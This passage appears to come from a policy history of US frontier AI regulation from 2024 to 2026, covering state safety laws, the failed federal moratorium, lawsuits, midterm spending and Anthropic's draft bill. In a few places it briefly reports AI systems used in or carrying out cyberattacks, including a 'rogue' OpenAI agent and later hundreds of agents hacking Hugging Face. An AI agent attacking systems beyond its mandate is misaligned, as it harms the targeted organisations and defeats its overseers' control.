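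After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Leicht added in a second essay, *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, that safety rules poll well but few voters rank them as a high priority. Republicans associated the rules with Democrats, who did little to defend them. He warned against another fight in California like the one over SB 1047.

Leicht's point about timing has partly held up. AI had caused no catastrophe by the time of the veto, and opponents constantly cited that. But the warnings about cyberattacks were early by only a year or two. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with the AI doing most of the work. In July 2026, according to Stan, a "rogue agent" of OpenAI's hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both incidents fell within the one to three years that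 Anthropic had forecast in August 2024.

The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic training make such a weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July. Both companies were judging what their models could do, and no known attack has followed, so people who were skeptical in 2024 still have some reason to be.

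His prediction of a stronger opposition has been less accurate. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws after the veto, and Anthropic endorsed California's. If state legislators had followed his advice to avoid such fights, these laws might not exist. But they are milder than SB 1047, which fits his view that the first bill asked for too much. SB 1047 may also have made the later bills look moderate.

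The partisan allies probably mattered less than he thought. In July 2024, before SB 1047 reached its final votes, the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump later revoked it along with 77 other Biden actions on the same day. A Republican successor would probably have revoked it no matter who had supported it. SB 1047 failed because Democrats, including Lofgren, Nancy Pelosi and Newsom, opposed it.

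Leicht's preferred alternative also has a mixed record. The Trump administration removed "safety" from the institute's name and changed its mission six months after he praised such bodies for largely avoiding partisan fights. But more of the institute's work survived than of the executive order, and he had also recommended giving such institutions a firmer legal basis, which Congress did not do.

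Leicht acknowledged that the case for waiting is weaker if AI could become very dangerous without smaller accidents first. Waiting has a drawback even when there are warnings, because a legislature needs time to act on them. When OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, the Commission was days away from gaining the power to demand access to frontier models, under a law that Europeans had negotiated while the danger was still hypothetical.

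## Frontier AI: the fight over overriding state laws, 2025 to 2026

Trump's revocation of Biden's order left little federal regulation of frontier AI to repeal, so in 2025 the contest moved to the states. Republican leaders twice failed that year to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Trump then issued an executive order directing lawsuits against state AI laws. In 2026 members of both parties drafted bills that would replace state laws with federal duties. Congress had enacted none of them by early December.

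### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had voted for the bill without knowing about the ban and would otherwise have voted no. Woolf writes in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that opposition picked up only after the House vote. Putting a benefit for one industry into a huge bill is a standard tactic in what James Q. Wilson called client politics, and it worked in the House.

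The Senate took up the bill under a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority but limits provisions to those that affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a funding condition. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that under his version, states that regulated AI would lose access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. This was much milder than the House text. But some Republican senators already wanted to protect their own states' AI laws, and according to Axios (2025), some also objected that his version put popular grants for internet access at risk.

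State officials of both parties lobbied hard against the ban. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, sent congressional leaders a letter that 16 other governors signed. Forty state attorneys general opposed the ban, by EPIC's count, and MeriTalk reported a letter from more than 260 state legislators. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, pointed out that her legislature had just passed a law to protect children from some uses of AI and would not meet again for almost two years, so it could not repair any damage the ban did. The ban's supporters included Trump's technology advisers, and Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the ban as the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies.

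Cruz tried to save the ban by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Their compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some kinds of state law. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and others protested to Blackburn's office, and she dropped the deal. Her vote may have been decisive. Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as other Republicans who had rebelled. Together with the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus, they made 50 votes, and Blackburn's was the 51st needed to remove the ban.

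Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because once the ban was sure to lose, its supporters had little reason to go on record for it. Cruz voted to remove it. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy. With a margin that narrow, Republican leaders could not lose another vote over AI.

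### Why the coalition held

The coalition against the ban included unions, child-safety groups, religious conservatives, populists such as Bannon, left-wing senators such as Bernie Sanders, and organizations worried about AI catastrophes. They could stay together while disagreeing about what the rules should be, because they only had to agree that Congress should not cancel state rules without replacing them.

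The reformers were also defending existing policy, which reformers don't usually do. In 2025 the states already had the power to regulate AI, and the companies needed Congress to act. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defenders of existing policy rarely split.

Reformers also had allies who stood to lose something themselves, as they did when insurers sued over air bags. This time the allies were governors, attorneys general and state legislators, who could lose state laws and federal grants. Many were Republicans, so they could reach Republican senators who would not have listened to a safety group.

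Members of the coalition wanted different things. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, said that removing the ban would let senators work together on a new federal framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Greene called the ban a violation of states' rights, an objection that would apply equally to a strict federal law that overrode the states. Paxton wanted Texas to remain a "light touch regulation state" with protections for children. The safety groups wanted binding rules on the most powerful models, which Paxton had not asked for. A coalition like this can defeat a ban, but a bill that replaced state rules with federal ones would probably divide it.

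### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add a provision overriding state AI laws, and Trump endorsed the idea. Scalise gave up in early December, saying that the defense bill was not the "best place" for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blames both defeats on asking for preemption without a meaningful federal standard. The article adds that Nathan Leamer, who ran a group financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just endorsed a federal framework that would have seemed too expansive six months earlier. It says industry might have to start from such a framework next time.

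On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that gave several parts of the government a role in fighting state AI laws.

- The attorney general was to create a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome".
- The Commerce Department was to list burdensome state laws by March 11, 2026. The order also threatened to withhold some federal grants, including money for broadband, from states with AI laws.
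- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain how its power over deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers were to propose legislation. Roll Call (2025) reported that the proposal would not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most data center infrastructure, or a state's own use of AI.

A president cannot cancel a state law. The law firm Pillsbury told its clients that state AI laws stay in force until the state changes them, a federal law preempts them or a court strikes them down. Trump's order therefore depended on judges and on Congress, which had just refused twice to override state AI laws.

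Trump's attempt to override state AI laws did not discourage the states much. According to the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026), legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Many of the bills were narrower than before, because lawmakers had learned from vetoes to target particular problems, such as how chatbots talk to children.

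### What the three frontier laws require

Three of the state laws apply to frontier AI, and their main duties are similar.

- *California's SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.
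- *New York's RAISE Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue threshold and also requires published frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation.
- *Illinois's SB 315*, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds an annual audit by an independent firm, beginning in 2028. It is the first state law to require one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The bill passed almost unanimously.

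These laws mostly require a company to write a safety plan, publish it and report when something goes wrong. SB 1047 would also have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Under the newer laws, the company largely decides what its plan should contain. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company is following its own policies, not whether they are good enough.

The new laws force companies to make promises, which the Federal Trade Commission could not do with online privacy in 2000. But companies still have some of the same incentive to keep those promises vague.

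The laws are also similar enough to weaken the complaint that they form a patchwork. A company that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours will easily meet California's deadline too. The complaint is stronger for laws on how businesses use AI, which differ much more from state to state.

### The lawsuits

The Justice Department created its task force in a January 9, 2026 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which repeated the warning about 50 different regulatory regimes. Since then the department has backed at least two lawsuits that Elon Musk's company xAI had started, neither of them about a frontier safety law.

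The Colorado suit concerned a 2024 law requiring companies to guard against discrimination in "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that help make important decisions about people. It was the only state AI law that Trump's order had criticized by name. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that Colorado was unconstitutionally forcing developers to build the state's preferred views into their products. The Justice Department joined the case that month, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), and a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement on April 27.

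Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking to suspend the case's deadlines, because the legislature might soon replace the law. The judge had not decided that xAI was right. The legislature replaced the law within weeks, and Governor Jared Polis signed the narrower act on May 14. The new act gives people information and certain rights when an automated tool influences an important decision about them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It leaves out the old act's bias audits and a provision on diversity that the Justice Department had challenged (Bloomberg Law, *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature*, 2026).

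Colorado was already moving to change its law before the lawsuit. LexBlog points out that Polis had invited changes when he signed the original law in 2024, and that the legislature had postponed it in August 2025. Polis, a Democrat, had also supported the ten-year moratorium. The suit probably affected the timing of the result and perhaps the provision on diversity. It also led to a further pause, which covers the new act too. According to LawFuel, the pause lasts until two weeks after the judge rules on a motion that xAI need not file until Colorado has finished writing its detailed rules. The state was still taking comments on those rules in late October, when EPIC and other groups asked for stronger ones.

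As in Europe, rules on many uses of AI were delayed or weakened, while the frontier laws in other states went ahead.

The Justice Department did worse in Minnesota, which had banned tools that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, with fines of up to $500,000 per violation. Only one state legislator had voted against the ban. xAI argued that it violated the First Amendment, and the department supported the company, even though the White House had said it would not target state laws protecting children. On September 4, 2026, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban while the case continued. His order, quoted in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026), cites a study which found that an image-editing tool on a social media site produced about 3 million sexualized images in its first 11 days, roughly 23,000 of them of children. The judge has not yet ruled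 on the constitutional question, and groups including the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota think some of the ban's wording goes too far.

The Federal Trade Commission's part in the campaign is also not aimed at frontier laws. In the summer of 2026, the Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat a company as deceptive if it steered its AI system's answers toward undisclosed goals, including ideological ones (Arnold & Porter (2026)). If a state required such steering, the Commission could argue that federal law overrides the requirement. But requiring a company to publish a safety plan does not change its model's answers. A policy statement also has less force than a regulation, and after *Loper Bright* judges need not defer to either.

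The government would have trouble challenging SB 53 on preemption grounds, because Congress has passed no law on frontier AI for SB 53 to conflict with. It could still bring constitutional arguments, such as a claim that requiring companies to publish a safety plan compels speech, but courts often let governments require companies to disclose facts. As of June, ABC News reported, the White House had given no sign that it would bring its own suit against a state's AI law or withhold money from a state because of one. It may still do either, and the administration has already used broadband money against state net neutrality rules.

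### Floor or ceiling

The federal proposals of 2026 offered more than those of 2025, but the main ones would still have limited how strict at least some state laws could be.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules in their place |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws regulating AI, for ten years | None |
| Attempt to amend the defense bill, late 2025 | State AI laws | No meaningful standard |
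| Great American AI Act, House draft, June 2026 | Laws on the development of AI models, for three years | Published safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an extent not yet public | A duty to design against catastrophic risks, and a power to block unsafe models |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks on catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. California's law uses essentially the same thresholds, so the federal duties would have started close to the state's existing ones, but with much larger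 possible fines.

The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model but not laws on how people use or deploy one. Trahan's office said in an explanatory document that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Under the draft, states could not write stricter rules for three years.

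Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the pro-safeguards group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn the current floor "into a federal ceiling". His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

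There is a good case for Obernolte and Trahan's approach. A company trains a model once for the whole country, so a single national rule makes more sense for training than for how landlords use AI. The three-year limit would also have forced Congress to revisit the question. But AI can change a lot in three years, and states could not have responded to a new danger while Congress debated.

Judges would also have had to decide which laws concern development, since some, such as a duty to test a model before releasing it, concern both development and deployment. After *Zeran* and *Geier*, reformers who accept a narrow preemption clause have reason to fear that a court will read it more broadly than they intended.

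The Senate negotiators went further on federal duties. In September, Reuters reported on talks among Cruz, Republican majority leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) summarized the terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a release, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests and how much power the government should have.

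If the final bill kept the blocking power, it would be stricter on catastrophic risk than any of the three state laws, so reformers could reasonably accept an override of state rules on that subject. They would have less reason to accept one that also covered child safety or discrimination, because a duty to prevent catastrophes would not replace state rules on those subjects. The reported terms do not settle the override's scope, which is the most important thing to know about it.

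State officials were not opposed to all federal rules. A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress on September 24 to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). In 2025, many state officials had rejected a federal ban on state AI laws that included no federal rules to replace them. That position is compatible with either federal minimum standards that states can exceed or strict federal standards that they cannot.

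### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of their success in key races to voters' opposition to AI data centers.

Two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, were focused on AI policy. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Public First supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats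 and one that supports Republicans.

Press reports gave very different spending totals, mostly because they counted different things. The main sources are *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which draws on other outlets' tallies, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an Intercept analysis of federal campaign records.

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
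|---|---|---|
| $200 million | Pledges in August 2025 to two new industry super PACs | Woolf |
| About $100 million | Leading the Future's funds at its launch; it had just over $20 million left at the end | Stan |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two networks in the primaries only | Sledge |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future's spending in the general election, mostly on safe seats | Stan |

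The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. According to Sledge, the two networks spent a combined $21.3 million for and against Bores, about 42 percent of their total spending in the primaries. Stan reports a slightly higher total, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First in support. Bores lost even though the networks spent more for him than against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a co-author of a law it disliked without electing an opponent of AI rules.

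After that the networks became more cautious. By late October, Sledge found, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million, spent through two linked super PACs to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans either network supported in the closest races also lost, according to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

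The results are weaker evidence for this than they might seem. In a wave election, most of the losing party's candidates do badly in close races, whoever pays for their ads. Graham might have lost by more without the $4.8 million, or by the same amount. Estimating the effect of the money would require comparing the candidates the networks backed with similar candidates they ignored, which is difficult because the networks did not choose at random. Victories by the candidates they backed in safe seats are no better as evidence, since those candidates would have won anyway.

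Spending could also influence legislators without changing any election result. Before the election, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that opposed the 2025 moratorium, was watching whether the super PACs would go after vulnerable members who did not support the industry. A legislator who saw Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores might hesitate to sponsor a bill like the RAISE Act. But legislators also saw Andrews use the issue of data centers against Graham.

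The clearest sign of public feeling came from local votes on the same day, when voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These measures probably came mostly from places where opponents had already organized, so the results don't show opinion across the country. People also object to data centers for local reasons, such as electricity prices and land, and someone who votes against one may have no view on whether an AI developer should publish a safety framework.

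The new majority may not protect state laws from preemption. Democrats oppose a bare moratorium, but Trahan put her name to a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, and Klobuchar has been negotiating one in the Senate. A federal standard will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

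## How well the historical pattern fits frontier AI

Only one of the six predictions drawn from the earlier cases has a clear result so far. Several will take years to test, and Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI.

| Prediction | Record by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Without a federal override, a binding state rule survives for five years | Congress twice declined to override the states in 2025, and California's law is in force | On course, but open until about 2030 |
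| A weaker federal override follows the first strict state rule within two years | The House passed a moratorium a year after Colorado's 2024 law, but some 2026 bills are stricter than state law | Right on timing, half right on strictness |
| An order without its own statute falls within a year of a change of party | Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day | Held |
| A statute passes over industry opposition only with a business ally or beneficiaries who are easy to count | No statute | Cannot be judged |
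| A scandal whose costs the industry absorbs brings no federal statute within two years | Hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 | Open until July 2028 |
| A bill that most of the original alarm-raisers oppose gets no floor vote | They still want binding rules | Not tested |

Correctly predicting the fate of Biden's order is weak evidence for the pattern, because anyone making predictions in late 2026 already knew that Trump had revoked it. Congress has passed no frontier AI law since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a simple forecast of no change within four years has done just as well.

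The partial miss on preemption is more informative. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced their draft in July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act. It would require outside evaluators, who must meet federal requirements themselves, to assess a company's models and practices for catastrophic risk (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Illinois's auditors will only check whether a company follows its own policies. Supporters of preemption probably offered more in 2026 because they had lost twice while offering nothing. The email marketers and swap dealers who benefited from earlier overrides never had to make similar concessions.

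The prediction about experts has not come true so far, because the researchers who raised the alarm have become more worried. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026). By the equivalent stage of the recombinant DNA debate, many leading biologists were lobbying against a law.

### Four kinds of reformer

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts American AI politics into six groups. The "Tech Right" wants light regulation, the pragmatists shape the text of bills, and the other four groups make up most of the reform coalition.

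- *Catastrophic-risk groups* think that advanced AI could be disastrous. They want binding rules on frontier companies now, with both parties behind them.
- *AI ethics groups* concentrate on harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination by automated systems. They have influence but do not spend money on elections.
- *Labor and left-wing populists* think the problem is who controls AI. Teachers' unions are among their donors, and they want to make the industry's campaign money an embarrassment to any politician who takes it.
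- *Conservative populists* distrust large technology companies and have turned against data centers. Some want few rules beyond the protection of children.

Every group in the coalition could oppose a bare moratorium on state laws. The FRONTIER Act would strain the coalition more, because it would override the three state frontier laws but leave state child-safety laws alone. Child-safety campaigners and conservative populists would keep what they had won. The catastrophic-risk groups would have to give up their state laws for the federal one, and the ethics groups would gain little.

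The catastrophic-risk groups already disagree about that trade. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who specializes in AI, calls the draft the best federal framework anyone has proposed but thinks it would do more harm than good as written, because it overrides too much state law (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). Worker and consumer advocates object that it would take away tools states are already using. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that Trahan's work on the draft put her at odds with House Democratic leaders, who were preparing their own AI agenda. Privacy advocates had much the same argument about state laws in 2000 and got no general statute.

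Alliances between left and right also depend on the president. In April 2025 Steve Bannon praised Lina Khan, who had chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, as one of the country's more important political figures. By November Khan was helping Zohran Mamdani prepare to be mayor of New York, and Bannon wanted the government to investigate whether Mamdani, a US citizen, was in the country legally. Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* concludes that the alliance fell apart once Trump embraced the AI industry. Even so, the attempt to put preemption in the defense bill failed a few weeks later.

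### The dispute over a mass movement

Safety advocates have mostly worked out of public view, in companies, government offices and think tanks. Some now want a popular campaign like the one on climate change. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, said the climate movement can include many quarreling groups because they all want to limit warming. She was unsure whether people who worry about copyright, jobs or extinction could agree on one such goal.

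*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht, 2025) makes the fullest case against trying to build a popular movement. Leicht argues that useful AI policies change as the technology does, whereas ordinary supporters commit to a specific demand and see any change as betrayal. A movement formed around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand two years later. He also expects more popular causes, such as hostility to big business, to take over the movement.

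Leicht contrasts AI with road safety, where campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. With AI, nobody can see whether the risk of a catastrophe is falling. The air bag case supports him, since official estimates of deaths were the reformers' best argument.

He also fears losing existing public support. Senators took the outcry against the 2025 moratorium seriously because they believed it was spontaneous, and opponents could dismiss a future outcry if safety donors had paid to organize it. Moderate groups can gain from radical allies, but only if the public can tell them apart, which is unlikely when the same donors pay for both.

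In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, by contrast, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that organized groups will decide what goes into the law. In his view, safety groups should join people who are angry about jobs, surveillance and data centers, or lawmakers will leave the safety groups' concerns out.

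Both sides can cite the April 2026 attack in which someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, though a single attack cannot show which side is right. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. For Leicht's side, the attack shows how easily one person can discredit everyone else in a movement. The Transformer article suggests instead that frightened people had no organized outlet.

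Leicht was probably right that other causes would outgrow AI safety. The largest public revolt of 2026 was against data centers, and it grew out of local disputes that safety groups could not have prevented by staying quiet. These groups can now only choose whether to join it. The do-not-call list is a somewhat encouraging precedent. It succeeded once Congress could count the people who wanted it, and local votes make opponents of data centers just as easy to count, but those voters have not asked for a frontier safety law.

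In an open letter of October 8, 2026, Bengio (2026) told employees of frontier AI companies who put safety first to leave (*Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*). He granted that they had real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thought that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with getting the next model ready for release. He also doubted that enough regulation would come in time. Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he had founded to build safer AI, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

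Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Important staff members who stayed at the company publicly endorsed the warning that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems (Benton (2026), *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*).

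Lawmakers will probably find a researcher who has given up a well-paid job more convincing than one who still depends on the company. But if everyone followed Bengio's advice, the companies would have fewer people willing to object to a dangerous release, and outside critics would know less about what was happening. Benton's choice avoids part of this problem, because METR sometimes gets to examine the companies' systems. A law guaranteeing evaluators that access would reduce the problem further.

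### Anthropic's draft bill

AI developers are paying for both sides of the political fight. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit linked to Public First, by Gage's account, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future. But the companies don't fall into two clear camps. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk both responded favorably in September when Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing AI development.

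In October the reform side fell out with Anthropic, its main business ally. The company had been sharing a draft federal bill with a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on October 16. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would have required outside evaluators and overridden the three state frontier laws but left child-safety laws in place. Safety advocates objected to several ways it differed from the FRONTIER Act.

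- *Evaluators* could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.
- *Blocking a model* would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not also tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.
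- *The threshold* used essentially the same figures for casualties and damage as the House draft of June, but the risk also had to be imminent, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).
- *State legislatures and courts* could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.
- *Later changes* would need another act of Congress, because the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

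Hashim concluded that the draft would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. He also thought some of its provisions were better than the FRONTIER Act's, including those on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the text was a discussion draft and did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints the reply and answers it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that Anthropic would revise the preemption language so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators. He defended the court's role in blocking a model as protection against abuse and compared it to urgent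 cases of workplace or chemical danger. He said the risk threshold came from California law. He also noted that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that does not limit regulation.

Mowshowitz answered that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that even in workplace cases, a court can issue an emergency order before hearing from the employer. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model before arguing its case. He said the government had already done this informally with Anthropic's Fable 5, which damaged relations with American allies.

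In 1978, Harvard and other universities wanted a preemption clause that would also have overridden stricter local rules. But the federal rules that would have replaced them were already written in detail, whereas Anthropic's draft left even the evaluators without standards.

The critics' best argument is that Congress rarely revises technology statutes, so a weak federal law that also stopped the states from acting could outlast many generations of AI models. Section 230, for example, has lasted thirty years. Anthropic's fear that officials would act arbitrarily is also reasonable, but FRONTIER's requirements for evaluators would not have increased that risk much.

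Six weeks later Amodei asked for much more. In an essay that Stanton (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license. He also wanted the government to have a defined procedure for blocking internal training as well as commercial releases, and he proposed a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days, and it had postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The essay lists principles and is not a bill, so we cannot tell from it what Anthropic would accept in a negotiation.

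Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives, doubts that the company leading the race should help to set its speed. Amodei partly agrees, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put everyone at risk. Anthropic now has a stronger interest in a law than it had in 2024, because it loses ground to competitors each time it voluntarily delays a model, and a law that bound them all would remove that disadvantage. Car insurers had a similar recurring reason to fight for air bags, since they had to pay claims. Anthropic's interest, however, lasts only as long as it keeps choosing to delay.

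### What people support and what decides their votes

Polls have shown for years that most people want rules on AI. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's latest survey of the British public, cited in the Transformer article on mass movements, 72 percent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023. American voters had turned against AI by early 2026, when an NBC News poll found that its net rating was worse than that of the immigration enforcement agency ICE.

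In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked relatively high.

It is harder to tell whether AI changes votes. According to Gage, 56 percent of voters in NBC's November 2026 exit poll said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice. That is strong evidence against Leicht's earlier claim that few voters treat the subject as a priority. But the question combined AI with data centers, and voters could name any number of major factors. The 56 percent would include someone who opposed a data center because of electricity prices and someone who worried about a child using a chatbot. The figure doesn't show how many people would have voted differently over a frontier safety law.

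The different framings therefore help different reformers.

Data centers move the most votes. By the summer, candidates in both parties had become skeptics. In *The year tech started losing*, Weigel (2026) found no campaign still promising voters a high-tech future.

Child safety has the widest support among politicians. The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and Trump's order against state AI laws all made exceptions for it. After the children's privacy act of 1998 passed, companies cited it as a reason not to pass a general privacy law. Similarly, if Congress protects children from chatbots, it might decide that it has dealt with AI.

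The public cares about jobs, and the June draft of the FRONTIER Act covered effects on workers as well as safety, according to Roll Call. This could bring unions into a coalition that the catastrophic-risk groups cannot build alone.

The fear of catastrophe has moved officials more than voters. Bullock writes that Trump administration officials spent months dismissing the national security risks, and that a remarkable shift came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. Benton writes that hundreds of OpenAI's agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Bengio described the summer's incidents to the UN Security Council in September (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Unlike the biologists of 1977, these reformers can cite actual incidents.

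Opponents of regulation mainly reply by pointing to competition with China. Amodei accepts that this is a serious concern and would combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports to China. Bengio rejects the argument because he thinks neither country is prepared to build frontier AI systems safely.

In Kingdon's terms, the problem is now visible and the political mood has changed, but reformers have several competing proposals rather than one finished proposal. They may also lack the votes. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that Trump's administration would veto anything the new Democratic Congress enacted. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might cooperate.

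### Where the comparison may break down

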